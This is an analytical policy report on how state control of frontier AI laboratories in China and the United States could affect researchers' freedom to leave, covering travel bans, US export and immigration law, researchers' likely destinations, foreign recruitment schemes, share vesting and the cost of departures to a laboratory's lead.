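Manus, a developer of AI agents, started in China in 2022 and soon moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. In December 2025 Meta announced that it would buy the company, for about $2 billion. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing three unnamed people, that Chinese officials had summoned chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao to Beijing, questioned them about foreign investment rules, and told them not to leave the country. The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China* said that neither man had been charged. Mint's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country* noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the Financial Times' account.

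China later ordered Meta to undo the purchase. In August, *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Manus was becoming independent again. It is unclear whether the two founders are now allowed to travel.

Manus moved abroad but could not escape Chinese control, because it had affiliates registered in China and its founders went back when officials called them. Officials would have found it much harder to hold a founder who had stayed in Singapore.

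### Signs of an effect on recruitment

The travel limits have had no clear effect on recruitment, but most of the data are too old to show one. According to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, 40.6% of top AI researchers worked in China in 2025, up from 27.1% in 2022, but that rise came before the limits spread to other private companies. The investor Kevin Xu, quoted in Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc khó thu hút nhân tài AI nước ngoài*, thinks travel controls are one reason China keeps its researchers. He also thinks a job at DeepSeek now carries about as much prestige as one at OpenAI, which could easily be the larger reason.

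Researchers were still returning to China after the first reports about DeepSeek employees' passports. *구글 17년 연구자·오픈AI 핵심 인재도 중국으로… 中의 AI 인재 ‘귀환 가속’* (이) reports that three headhunters told the Financial Times in April 2026 that they had helped more than 30 researchers move there from the United States in twelve months, compared with fewer than ten the year before. These moves came before the wider limits of May. At least one former Google and OpenAI researcher, Tian Yonglong, joined Tencent in July, but one hire does not establish a trend, and other researchers may have quietly decided against returning.

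Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, said in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that returns to China "might be one way journeys". Bloomberg raised the possibility that ambitious engineers will go abroad earlier in their careers, before officials consider them important. That loss would take years to appear in counts of top researchers.

### Stopping an American company

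Redwood Research argues that a company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, including its model weights, to escape American control. The president could block the transfer of everything except the staff without asking Congress.

Export controls apply when a company takes controlled chips out of the country, even if it still owns them. The president could restrict transfers of money and intellectual property under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law for dealing with an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. It lets the president block transactions in which a foreign person or country has an interest, and almost any relocation would involve a foreign bank, landlord or supplier. People who break either set of rules can go to prison.

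A frontier company could hardly move in secret, because it would need to move millions of chips, and chip smugglers often work in batches of a few thousand. If it left its chips behind, it would have to buy new ones from manufacturers that depend on American equipment and software, and the US government could threaten to cut those manufacturers off. It would also lose its American banks and investors.

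The argument is convincing about chips and fairly convincing about money. It is weaker on model weights, because an employee can copy them onto a few drives, and punishing the employee doesn't recover the copies. IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges blocked restrictions on TikTok partly for that reason. A company could try the same defense for its weights. Officials would do better to rely on export controls, although the Trump administration rescinded the most relevant rule in May 2025. The Biden administration had written it that January, and it would have required licenses to export the weights of the most capable closed models.

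Courts could limit IEEPA in other ways, as the Supreme Court did when it ruled against Trump's tariffs. Redwood Research replies that the tariffs were taxes, while blocking a move would be an outright restriction. This distinction seems right, since the law expressly mentions blocking transactions.

Blocking a move would be legally easier than taking over the company. Redwood Research notes that the parts of the Defense Production Act that allowed the government to seize property have expired. A company that waits until a takeover looks likely might therefore be too late to leave.

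### Expertise held in memory

Redwood Research also claims that companies that left would probably not be able to compete with those that stayed on their staff's expertise alone. Anthropic's history suggests that this is true only if the staff can't get chips. Its founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020 without OpenAI's weights, and within a few years they had built one of OpenAI's main rivals. But they had American investors and cloud providers, which a company fleeing the United States would lack.

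Staff who joined an established foreign laboratory would not need to rebuild everything. ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, who had spent 17 years at Google and worked on its Gemini models, to lead basic research at its main AI group. Tencent put Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, in charge of its language models and the systems that train and run them. Their new employers evidently valued their knowledge highly, although the appointments don't prove that it improved the models.

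The memory claim therefore holds for a whole company trying to start again abroad without chips, but not for twenty researchers who each join a foreign rival. The government would find those individual departures the hardest to stop.

### An American citizen's right to leave

Redwood Research accepts that its measures probably would not stop individuals from leaving with their own money. IEEPA exempts transactions that are ordinarily part of travel, so the president can't use it to stop someone from buying a plane ticket.

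The Constitution also protects travel. In Kent v. Dulles (1958), the Supreme Court held that the right to travel is part of the liberty that the Fifth Amendment protects, and that the State Department could not refuse passports over communist beliefs without authority from Congress. The department had refused passports to scientists on these grounds, including the chemist Linus Pauling, who was denied one in 1952 and missed a scientific meeting in London.

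There is an exception for national security. In Haig v. Agee (1981), the court let the government revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing American agents abroad. Citizens need a passport to enter most countries, so revoking one works much like an exit ban. Officials could argue that a researcher who planned to explain secret training methods to a foreign laboratory would also cause serious damage. They would have a much weaker case against someone who only wanted to live in London or work on something else.

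### Foreign nationals

The government has more direct power to stop foreign nationals from leaving than to stop its own citizens. Immigration rules still let officials keep a foreigner in the country if the departure would harm the country's interests, for example because the person is likely to reveal defense information. The person can ask for a hearing. The government used a similar power to keep Qian Xuesen from leaving.

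Export controls are more likely to push foreign staff out. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. If the government put training code on the control list, an American company might need a license before showing its code to a Chinese engineer on a work visa. Permanent residents and refugees are exempt.

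An engineer who can't see the code may be dismissed because they can't do the job. A dismissed worker on an H-1B, a common work visa, usually has up to 60 days to find another employer, change status or leave the country. A rule meant to keep knowledge from China could therefore send an engineer back there who already remembers much of it.

### Secrecy and foreign employers

People who receive classified information sign a lifelong promise not to disclose it. They may resign whenever they like, but they can't use those secrets in their next job. In Snepp v. United States (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer give up his earnings from a book he had published without the agency's review, even though the government did not claim that the book contained secrets.

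The government generally can't classify information that a private company produces for itself, apart from certain nuclear information. If it took over the company, it could classify new research and perhaps much of the old. A researcher who moved to a rival might then commit a crime by explaining a training method there. Investigators would have trouble proving this, because a researcher's general skill is hard to separate from knowledge of a specific secret.

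American law restricts only some groups of citizens from working for foreign governments. Former staff in certain intelligence posts can't work for any foreign government for 30 months, and can never work for some, including China's, without a waiver. Others need a license to help a foreign military. Three former American intelligence and military personnel who had built hacking systems for the United Arab Emirates agreed in 2021 to pay about $1.7 million to settle criminal charges.

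The closest existing limit on AI researchers is a US rule from October 2022 that required American citizens and permanent residents to get a license before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. Several companies quickly told their American staff to stop such work. The government could try to write a similar rule for training advanced models, which would apply even to researchers who had already emigrated, as long as they remained American citizens.

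Moving to a domestic rival is much easier. California refuses to enforce nearly all non-compete agreements, even those that workers signed in other states. Trade-secret law still applies, so engineers may use their skills at a new company but may not take files with them. A judge sentenced Anthony Levandowski, who left Google's self-driving car project for Uber, to 18 months in prison for taking a confidential document, though Trump later pardoned him. Congress could override California's ban on non-competes for a nationalized laboratory.

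### Whether the government can compel work

The Defense Production Act can't compel an individual to work. It lets the president make companies put government orders first, but it excludes "contracts of employment". If officials ordered Anthropic to supply a model, the company would have to obey, but any engineer there could quit the same day. The Thirteenth Amendment, which bans slavery and involuntary servitude, would be a further obstacle to making engineers stay.

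Military conscription is the main exception. The United States drafted doctors as a separate group after 1950, so Congress could in theory draft AI researchers. This would be an extreme step, since Congress refused to create compulsory civilian service even when President Roosevelt asked for it during the Second World War. Drafted researchers could also quietly withhold effort.

### Deterring recruits and hastening departures

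Travel limits can reduce departures from a laboratory and still shrink it if they deter recruits. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and loses 150 a year. To replace them, it makes 300 offers, and half the candidates accept. If travel limits cut departures to 100 but only a quarter of candidates now accept, the laboratory hires 75 people and ends the year 25 short. A third of candidates would have to accept for it to stay the same size.

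Present staff may also leave before the controls arrive. Foreign nationals have the most reason to, because the government could both exclude them from the work and stop them from going home. If controls would come without warning, leaving early makes sense when

*chance of controls × cost of being held > cost of leaving now.*

A researcher who would give up $1 million by leaving today, and who would pay $5 million to avoid being trapped later, should leave once the chance of controls passes 20%. If the government reliably gave advance notice, the researcher could safely wait. But a government that wants to keep people from leaving has a strong reason not to give notice, and once researchers understand that, even a rumor of controls could prompt them to go.

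## Where AI researchers would go

Researchers who left a state-controlled AI laboratory would most often join another American laboratory, if it was free to hire them. The next most likely destinations are probably, in order, a new company, a university or nonprofit, a life outside AI, and a job abroad. There is good evidence about moves between companies but little about the rest, because a person who joins a rival is much easier to trace than one who takes a year off.

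### Rival laboratories and new companies

The best recent data are about Google DeepMind. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) uses figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff, on the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind over twelve months. Of those, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The remaining 40% went to other employers, start-ups or universities, or retired. Zeki relies on public information, so it may miss people who left quietly.

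DeepMind's recent history resembles a very mild takeover. Google directed the laboratory toward its Gemini products and delayed some sensitive papers by six months to keep them from competitors. One former engineer said people who had joined a research laboratory "suddenly" had to build products. In the spring of 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 people for every one who left, but by the summer of 2026 the figure was about two. Staff also mentioned cash offers from Meta and Microsoft and shares in companies that had not yet listed, so the loss of freedom was only one reason people left.

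People who leave an AI laboratory do not spread evenly among its rivals. Fortune (2025) reported data from the venture capital firm SignalFire showing that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. For DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. According to OODA Loop, Amodei refused to match Meta's largest offers and said his employees were staying anyway, so pay alone doesn't explain Anthropic's advantage. If the government took over one laboratory, a single well-regarded rival might get most of the people who left.

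Starting a company comes second because only some researchers can raise the money. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, who had backed Anthropic in court that spring, left Google with three other senior researchers to start Discovery Loop. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, raised $1.1 billion for his London start-up, Ineffable Intelligence. Most engineers could not start a company like these, but they could join one.

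Many founders return to a large laboratory. Noam Shazeer left Google in 2021 to start Character.AI, came back in 2024, and moved to OpenAI in June 2026. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, and two of her cofounders had returned to OpenAI by early 2026. A start-up might therefore give researchers only a temporary way out if the state later took over the laboratories they would otherwise rejoin.

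### Universities, nonprofits and leaving the field

Universities would suit researchers who object mainly to secrecy, but they pay far less and have too little compute to train a frontier model. Nonprofits mostly hire people who work on safety or policy. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded a forecasting nonprofit, and Miles Brundage left the same year to do independent policy research. Neither man's job was to train models, so their moves are weak evidence of what engineers would do.

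People with large savings can easily leave AI altogether, but it is hard to tell whether someone has left for good. Josh Engels and Jacob Coxon resigned over safety in 2026 without announcing new employers, and either could return to the field. Ranking an exit from AI below a university job is therefore partly a guess.

Moving abroad would probably be the least common choice. Even among the top Chinese-origin researchers in the United States, who could return to a country with strong laboratories, only about 2.3% left each year between 2019 and 2025. But someone who grew up in London or Toronto may well prefer a job there to one at an American university.

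### One laboratory or all of them

If the state controlled every leading laboratory, it would close off the most popular destination and could also restrict new companies.

| Destination | State controls one laboratory | State controls all the leading ones |
|---|---|---|
| Rival US laboratory | Most likely | Closed, apart from small firms |
| New company | Likely for well-known researchers | Only if the government allows it and compute is available |
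| University or nonprofit | Uncommon | More common |
| Work outside AI | Uncommon | Probably the most common, for example in finance or chip design |
| Abroad | Rare | More common, especially among foreign nationals |

Taking over the whole industry, rather than one laboratory, could reduce resignations but increase the number of people who leave the country. In an invented example, 100 people leave a single nationalized laboratory. Eighty join rivals or start-ups, 15 go to universities or leave the field, and five go abroad. If the state had taken over the whole industry, perhaps half of those 80 would stay in their jobs. If 30 of the other 40 chose a university or work outside AI and ten went abroad, the laboratory would lose 60 people instead of 100, but the country would lose 15 instead of five.

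### Researchers and the wider AI workforce

Figures on AI talent often combine workers who develop and install AI systems with the much smaller group of researchers who advance the technology. In *Where Will Tomorrow's AI Geniuses Go?*, a Boston Consulting Group report, Lang, Zhukov and colleagues (2025) separated the two. They counted 488,000 AI workers in the United States, with a net gain of 32,000 from abroad over three years. Most of these workers could leave without slowing frontier research.

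Far fewer AI researchers seem to be moving to the United States. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, with an 80% fall in the last year alone. These figures imply that arrivals had dropped by only 45% before the last year. Some of the latest fall may reflect a delay in recent moves appearing in public records. The data also come from Zeki, which does not track researchers in China, so they may miss much of the largest flow, which is from China.

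Estimates of net AI migration to the United States conflict. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* says Zeki's 2025 report found that about as many top AI people were leaving the country as arriving. But Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers, from a sample of more than 10,000 authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference.

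Both could be right, since the Carnegie figure seems to compare where authors earned their first degrees with where they work now. In that sample, 34% worked in the United States but only 13% had studied there as undergraduates, a difference of 21 points, or roughly 2,100 people. The gain therefore built up over whole careers and could last for years after new arrivals stopped. For a nationalized laboratory, a fall in arrivals would mainly make it harder to replace the people who left.

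### Moving abroad

No public dataset shows how many researchers each country has gained from American laboratories, so the table gives the size of each country's existing research community and whatever is known about researchers' movements. The counts of AI authors and inventors come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Most of the pay figures are base salaries from Lang and colleagues. For Britain, the table uses a general pay range for western and northern Europe from Marinescu's *The silent exodus of the AI elite*.

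| Destination | Compute | Pay | Visas | Laboratories | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | One large public machine with about 5,400 Nvidia chips, plus private data centers | $90,000–150,000 for senior staff | Global Talent visa needs no job offer | Google DeepMind, offices of US companies | 34,370; gains some from Germany and France |
| Canada | C$2 billion public program | $158,000 at Cohere | Two-week target for some skilled workers | Cohere, Mila | 31,450; net movement unclear |
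| European Union | About 5% of the world total | $127,000 at Mistral | Vary by country; 10–14 days in Finland | Mistral | Germany 48,520, France 18,820; loses senior staff |
| Gulf states | Very large planned sites that need US chip licenses | $124,000–127,000 in Abu Dhabi | Ten-year residence in the UAE | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | About 6,500 in the UAE and Saudi Arabia |
| China | About 15% of the world total, with US limits on chips | Very high for a few returnees | None for citizens | DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot | At least 30 known returns from the US in a year |

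American laboratories pay about twice as much as foreign ones outside China. Lang and colleagues found average base salaries of about $267,000 at five American companies and $134,000 at five foreign ones. Including shares would widen the gap, because they are rarer and less generous in Europe, according to Marinescu. In the Gulf, low taxes make up part of the difference.

Britain is probably the easiest choice for someone who wants to keep doing frontier research, because DeepMind is there and several American companies have London offices. But DeepMind is American-owned too, so if the US government took over any of these employers' parent companies, their researchers in London would also work for the US government, though the British government might object.

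Europe's recent gains look weaker than some reports suggest. IO+'s *Europe becomes the new safe harbor for global AI talent* (2026) claims that more tech professionals now move from the United States to Europe than the other way, but tech professionals are a broader group than AI researchers. Carnegie found that 60% of the elite AI researchers who studied in Europe stayed there, compared with 89% in the United States, though it also found that Europe had become a slightly more attractive place to work since 2022. The Gulf states have money and at least one strong institution, but their research community is small. AI World lists Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence among the institutions that stood out at NeurIPS.

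China offers frontier research on a scale few other countries can match. Carnegie found that 69% of its elite researchers now stay, up from 57% in 2022, and Hoover Institution researchers found that over half of the DeepSeek authors they could trace had never held a post outside China. Returnees would therefore add to an already strong field but would not be essential to it. However, China restricts travel by leading AI staff, so it is a poor choice for anyone escaping state control.

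### Schemes to recruit American scientists

Governments and universities abroad began recruiting American scientists in early 2025, after the Trump administration cut research grants. They emphasize stable funding and academic freedom, according to Fortune's *‘I don’t think here is our home anymore’* (2026).

| Scheme | Money | People |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Place for Science, Aix-Marseille University | €15 million | About 300 applicants for some 20 places; eight arrived by June 2025 |
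| Choose Europe, European Union | €500 million for 2025–2027 | Funds several kinds of grant |
| Global Talent Fund, United Kingdom | £54 million over five years | 60 to 80 planned |
| APART-USA, Austria | About €500,000 each | 25 chosen in 2025 |
| Canada's recruitment program | Up to C$1.7 billion over 13 years | More than 1,000 planned |

Most of these numbers describe plans, and confirmed arrivals are few compared with the hundreds of thousands of scientists in the United States. Drudge Retort's *Meet the Researchers Leaving US Due to Trump's Funding Cuts*, a repost of an Associated Press story, says there is no way to quantify the overall change. It cites an April 2026 report from a coalition that lobbies for research funding, which found that more than half of American states had lost scientists to foreign programs. A state counts even if it has lost only a few people, so the finding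 shows how widespread the losses are rather than how large.

According to the same story, physics PhD graduates left the country in 2025 at the highest rate in 30 years. This is better evidence of a change, although new graduates can move more easily than staff with houses and children in school.

These schemes are a weak guide to what AI company researchers would do. They mainly attract academics who have lost federal grants or expect to, while company researchers have never depended on those grants. A university post in Marseille would also mean a very large pay cut for them. European companies could pay more, and *America's scientists are looking abroad. Can European business cash in?* (Birchall, 2026) reports that some are trying to recruit American scientists too.

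### The proposal to call researchers home

In November 2025, a group that included several members of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) that middle powers build frontier AI together. The paper argues that such a project could "call home" a large share, perhaps a majority, of the world's leading researchers by offering good salaries and a responsible purpose. Its main evidence is that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China.

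The figure of 87 is much too high an estimate of how many people the project could bring back. It comes from the 100 most-cited people who label their Google Scholar profiles "machine learning", and it includes anyone who either comes from a third country or works in one. Yoshua Bengio, a coauthor of the proposal and one of the most-cited scientists in the world, would count toward the 87, but the project wouldn't need to bring him back because he already works in Montreal.

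The figure also includes researchers from countries such as Russia and Iran, which would be unlikely to join. Citations favor people with long academic careers, who may not know how to train the newest models.

Suppose 40 of the 87 already work in countries that might join. Of the Chinese-origin researchers Carnegie followed, 13% moved over six years. At that rate, about six of the remaining 47 would return home in the same period. A US takeover could raise that number considerably, especially if it excluded foreign nationals. Lang and colleagues estimated that 67% of 139 highly cited AI researchers at American institutions were foreign nationals, though some of them were Chinese and the estimate relied partly on where people had studied.

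Compute is a larger obstacle. In the data on known AI computing clusters that Abecassis and colleagues cite, the United States has the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and the other six members of the G7 have 79,000 between them. The European Union plans five sites with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. That would be a big improvement, but world AI compute has been growing 3.3-fold a year. If American capacity grew at that rate for two years, it would reach almost 12 million H100 equivalents.

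Abecassis and colleagues reply that DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to the frontier while spending much less, and that the partners could focus on reliable models. That focus might appeal to researchers who leave American laboratories over safety. The project would appeal less to those who object to governments directing research, since it would belong to several governments.

### Who would leave first

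Foreign nationals would probably be among the first to go, because many could not get a security clearance even if they wanted to stay. Lang and colleagues estimated that foreign nationals hold nearly 40% of AI-related jobs at leading American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Fewer would probably be excluded, because the estimate is based on where people were born or studied, and some have since become citizens.

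Researchers who leave the laboratory would not necessarily have to leave the United States. IO+ reports that since September 2025 employers have had to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B visa, but official guidance exempted most workers who were already in the country and changed employers. For foreign researchers, going home would be harder to reverse than changing employers. Many Chinese researchers already avoid foreign travel for fear that officials will not let them back in, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025).

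People with savings can resign without another job. They are often senior, so others notice when they leave. Dean had spent 27 years at Google and Silver nearly 13 at DeepMind, but both started companies instead of retiring. Savings seem to make researchers more willing to take risks without making them want to stop working.

People with strong objections, such as the alignment researchers in jhallard's scenario, would leave early even if they had to give up a lot. Those who were also wealthy and foreign would have even more reason to go. Others would probably wait to see how the government treated their shares.

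### Unvested shares and stock-market listings

AI companies give staff much of their pay in shares that vest, or become the employee's property, in installments, commonly over four years. An engineer with an $8 million grant who leaves after one year keeps $2 million and gives up $6 million. The prospect of that loss keeps people only until a rival offers to make it up, as rich laboratories often do for the researchers they most want.

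A stock-market listing can give staff a reason to stay until it happens and make it easier for them to leave afterwards. Employees of a private company can usually sell shares only when the company arranges it, so many wait for a listing. They can sell their vested shares freely once the company has listed and a restriction, typically six months, has passed. A government that took over just before a listing would take away the reward staff had been waiting for. If it took over a year later, many of them would already be rich enough to leave.

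Researchers' choices also depend heavily on who controls their shares. OpenAI's exit agreements once let the company threaten to take away vested shares from departing employees who wouldn't promise not to criticize it. The company dropped the practice in May 2024 after journalists reported it. A government owner would find it hard to defend such a condition in court because the First Amendment would apply.

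In a takeover, the Constitution would require the government to pay for property it took. Vested shares are clearly property, but unvested shares are only promised to staff who stay, and a court might value them at much less. Canceling unvested shares or paying them out all at once would remove a financial reason to stay. The government would keep more people by paying the original amounts on the original dates to those who remained.

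Replacing employees' unvested shares would be expensive and probably unpopular. When the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, their shares lost nearly all their remaining value. The two companies then planned about $210 million in retention payments for some 7,600 employees, an average of less than $28,000 each, and members of Congress objected. A laboratory with 1,000 employees who each had $6 million in unvested shares would need $6 billion to replace those shares.

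Milder state control could also make shares less valuable. jhallard expects investors to pay less for a company's shares once they see that the government might requisition its technology, which would lower employees' pay before officials had taken anything. But a 5% government stake might barely affect the share price, and some investors might see it as protection.

### What a departure would cost

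jhallard believes that the knowledge of a handful of researchers decides whether a laboratory is at the frontier or in the middle of the pack. In support, the essay suggests that a researcher in the top 1% may earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th percentile. High pay shows that companies believe in this difference, but they could be overpaying during a boom.

Meta's experience counts partly against the idea that the knowledge belongs to individuals. If it belonged entirely to them, Meta should have acquired it by hiring top researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind in 2025. Yet jhallard wrote in early 2026 that Meta had still not regained a place among the leading American laboratories. jhallard thinks success depends on particular combinations of people, which implies that losing most of one team would do more damage than losing the same number from across the company.

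OpenAI also remained one of the leading laboratories after prominent staff left in 2024, including Ilya Sutskever, Mira Murati and John Schulman, a cofounder who led much of the work behind ChatGPT. But it was growing quickly and could hire almost anyone it wanted. A nationalized laboratory with slower hiring, lower pay and security checks would recover more slowly from such losses.

Delay is probably the best measure of the damage from departures. jhallard put the American lead over Chinese laboratories at about seven months in early 2026. If departures delayed the next model by three months, they would use up more than 40% of that lead. If the state controlled only one laboratory, the people who left might speed up an American rival, so the country would lose much less time than the laboratory.

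AI systems may reduce dependence on human researchers by doing more of the research. jhallard describes daily work at frontier laboratories as mostly software development, which coding models speed up. Google said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, and a year later Amodei said that Claude wrote about 90% of the code on many Anthropic teams.

Such figures are weak evidence of how many researchers a laboratory could lose without serious harm to its work. They measure how much code the models wrote, but the scarce skill is deciding which experiments to run and working out why one failed. Engineers also still reviewed the models' code. The companies that reported the figures sell these tools, and outsiders cannot check the numbers.

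People can also misjudge their own gains from AI. In a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the result is now useful mainly as a warning about self-reported productivity.

Automation could even make each remaining researcher harder to replace. SignalFire (2026) reports that one capable engineer with AI tools can now do work that used to require five or six specialists. SignalFire invests in technology companies and may be too enthusiastic. If it is right, though, two people with AI could do the work of a team of 12. The larger team would keep most of its knowledge if two people left, but the smaller team would have nobody left.

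A nationalized laboratory would have a new advantage over the researchers who left, because it would keep its unreleased models and any records those models had made of past experiments. It might therefore recover some knowledge that would once have left with the staff. Researchers who joined a rival company could use that company's models, but those who went to a university or a small start-up might lose their most useful source of help.
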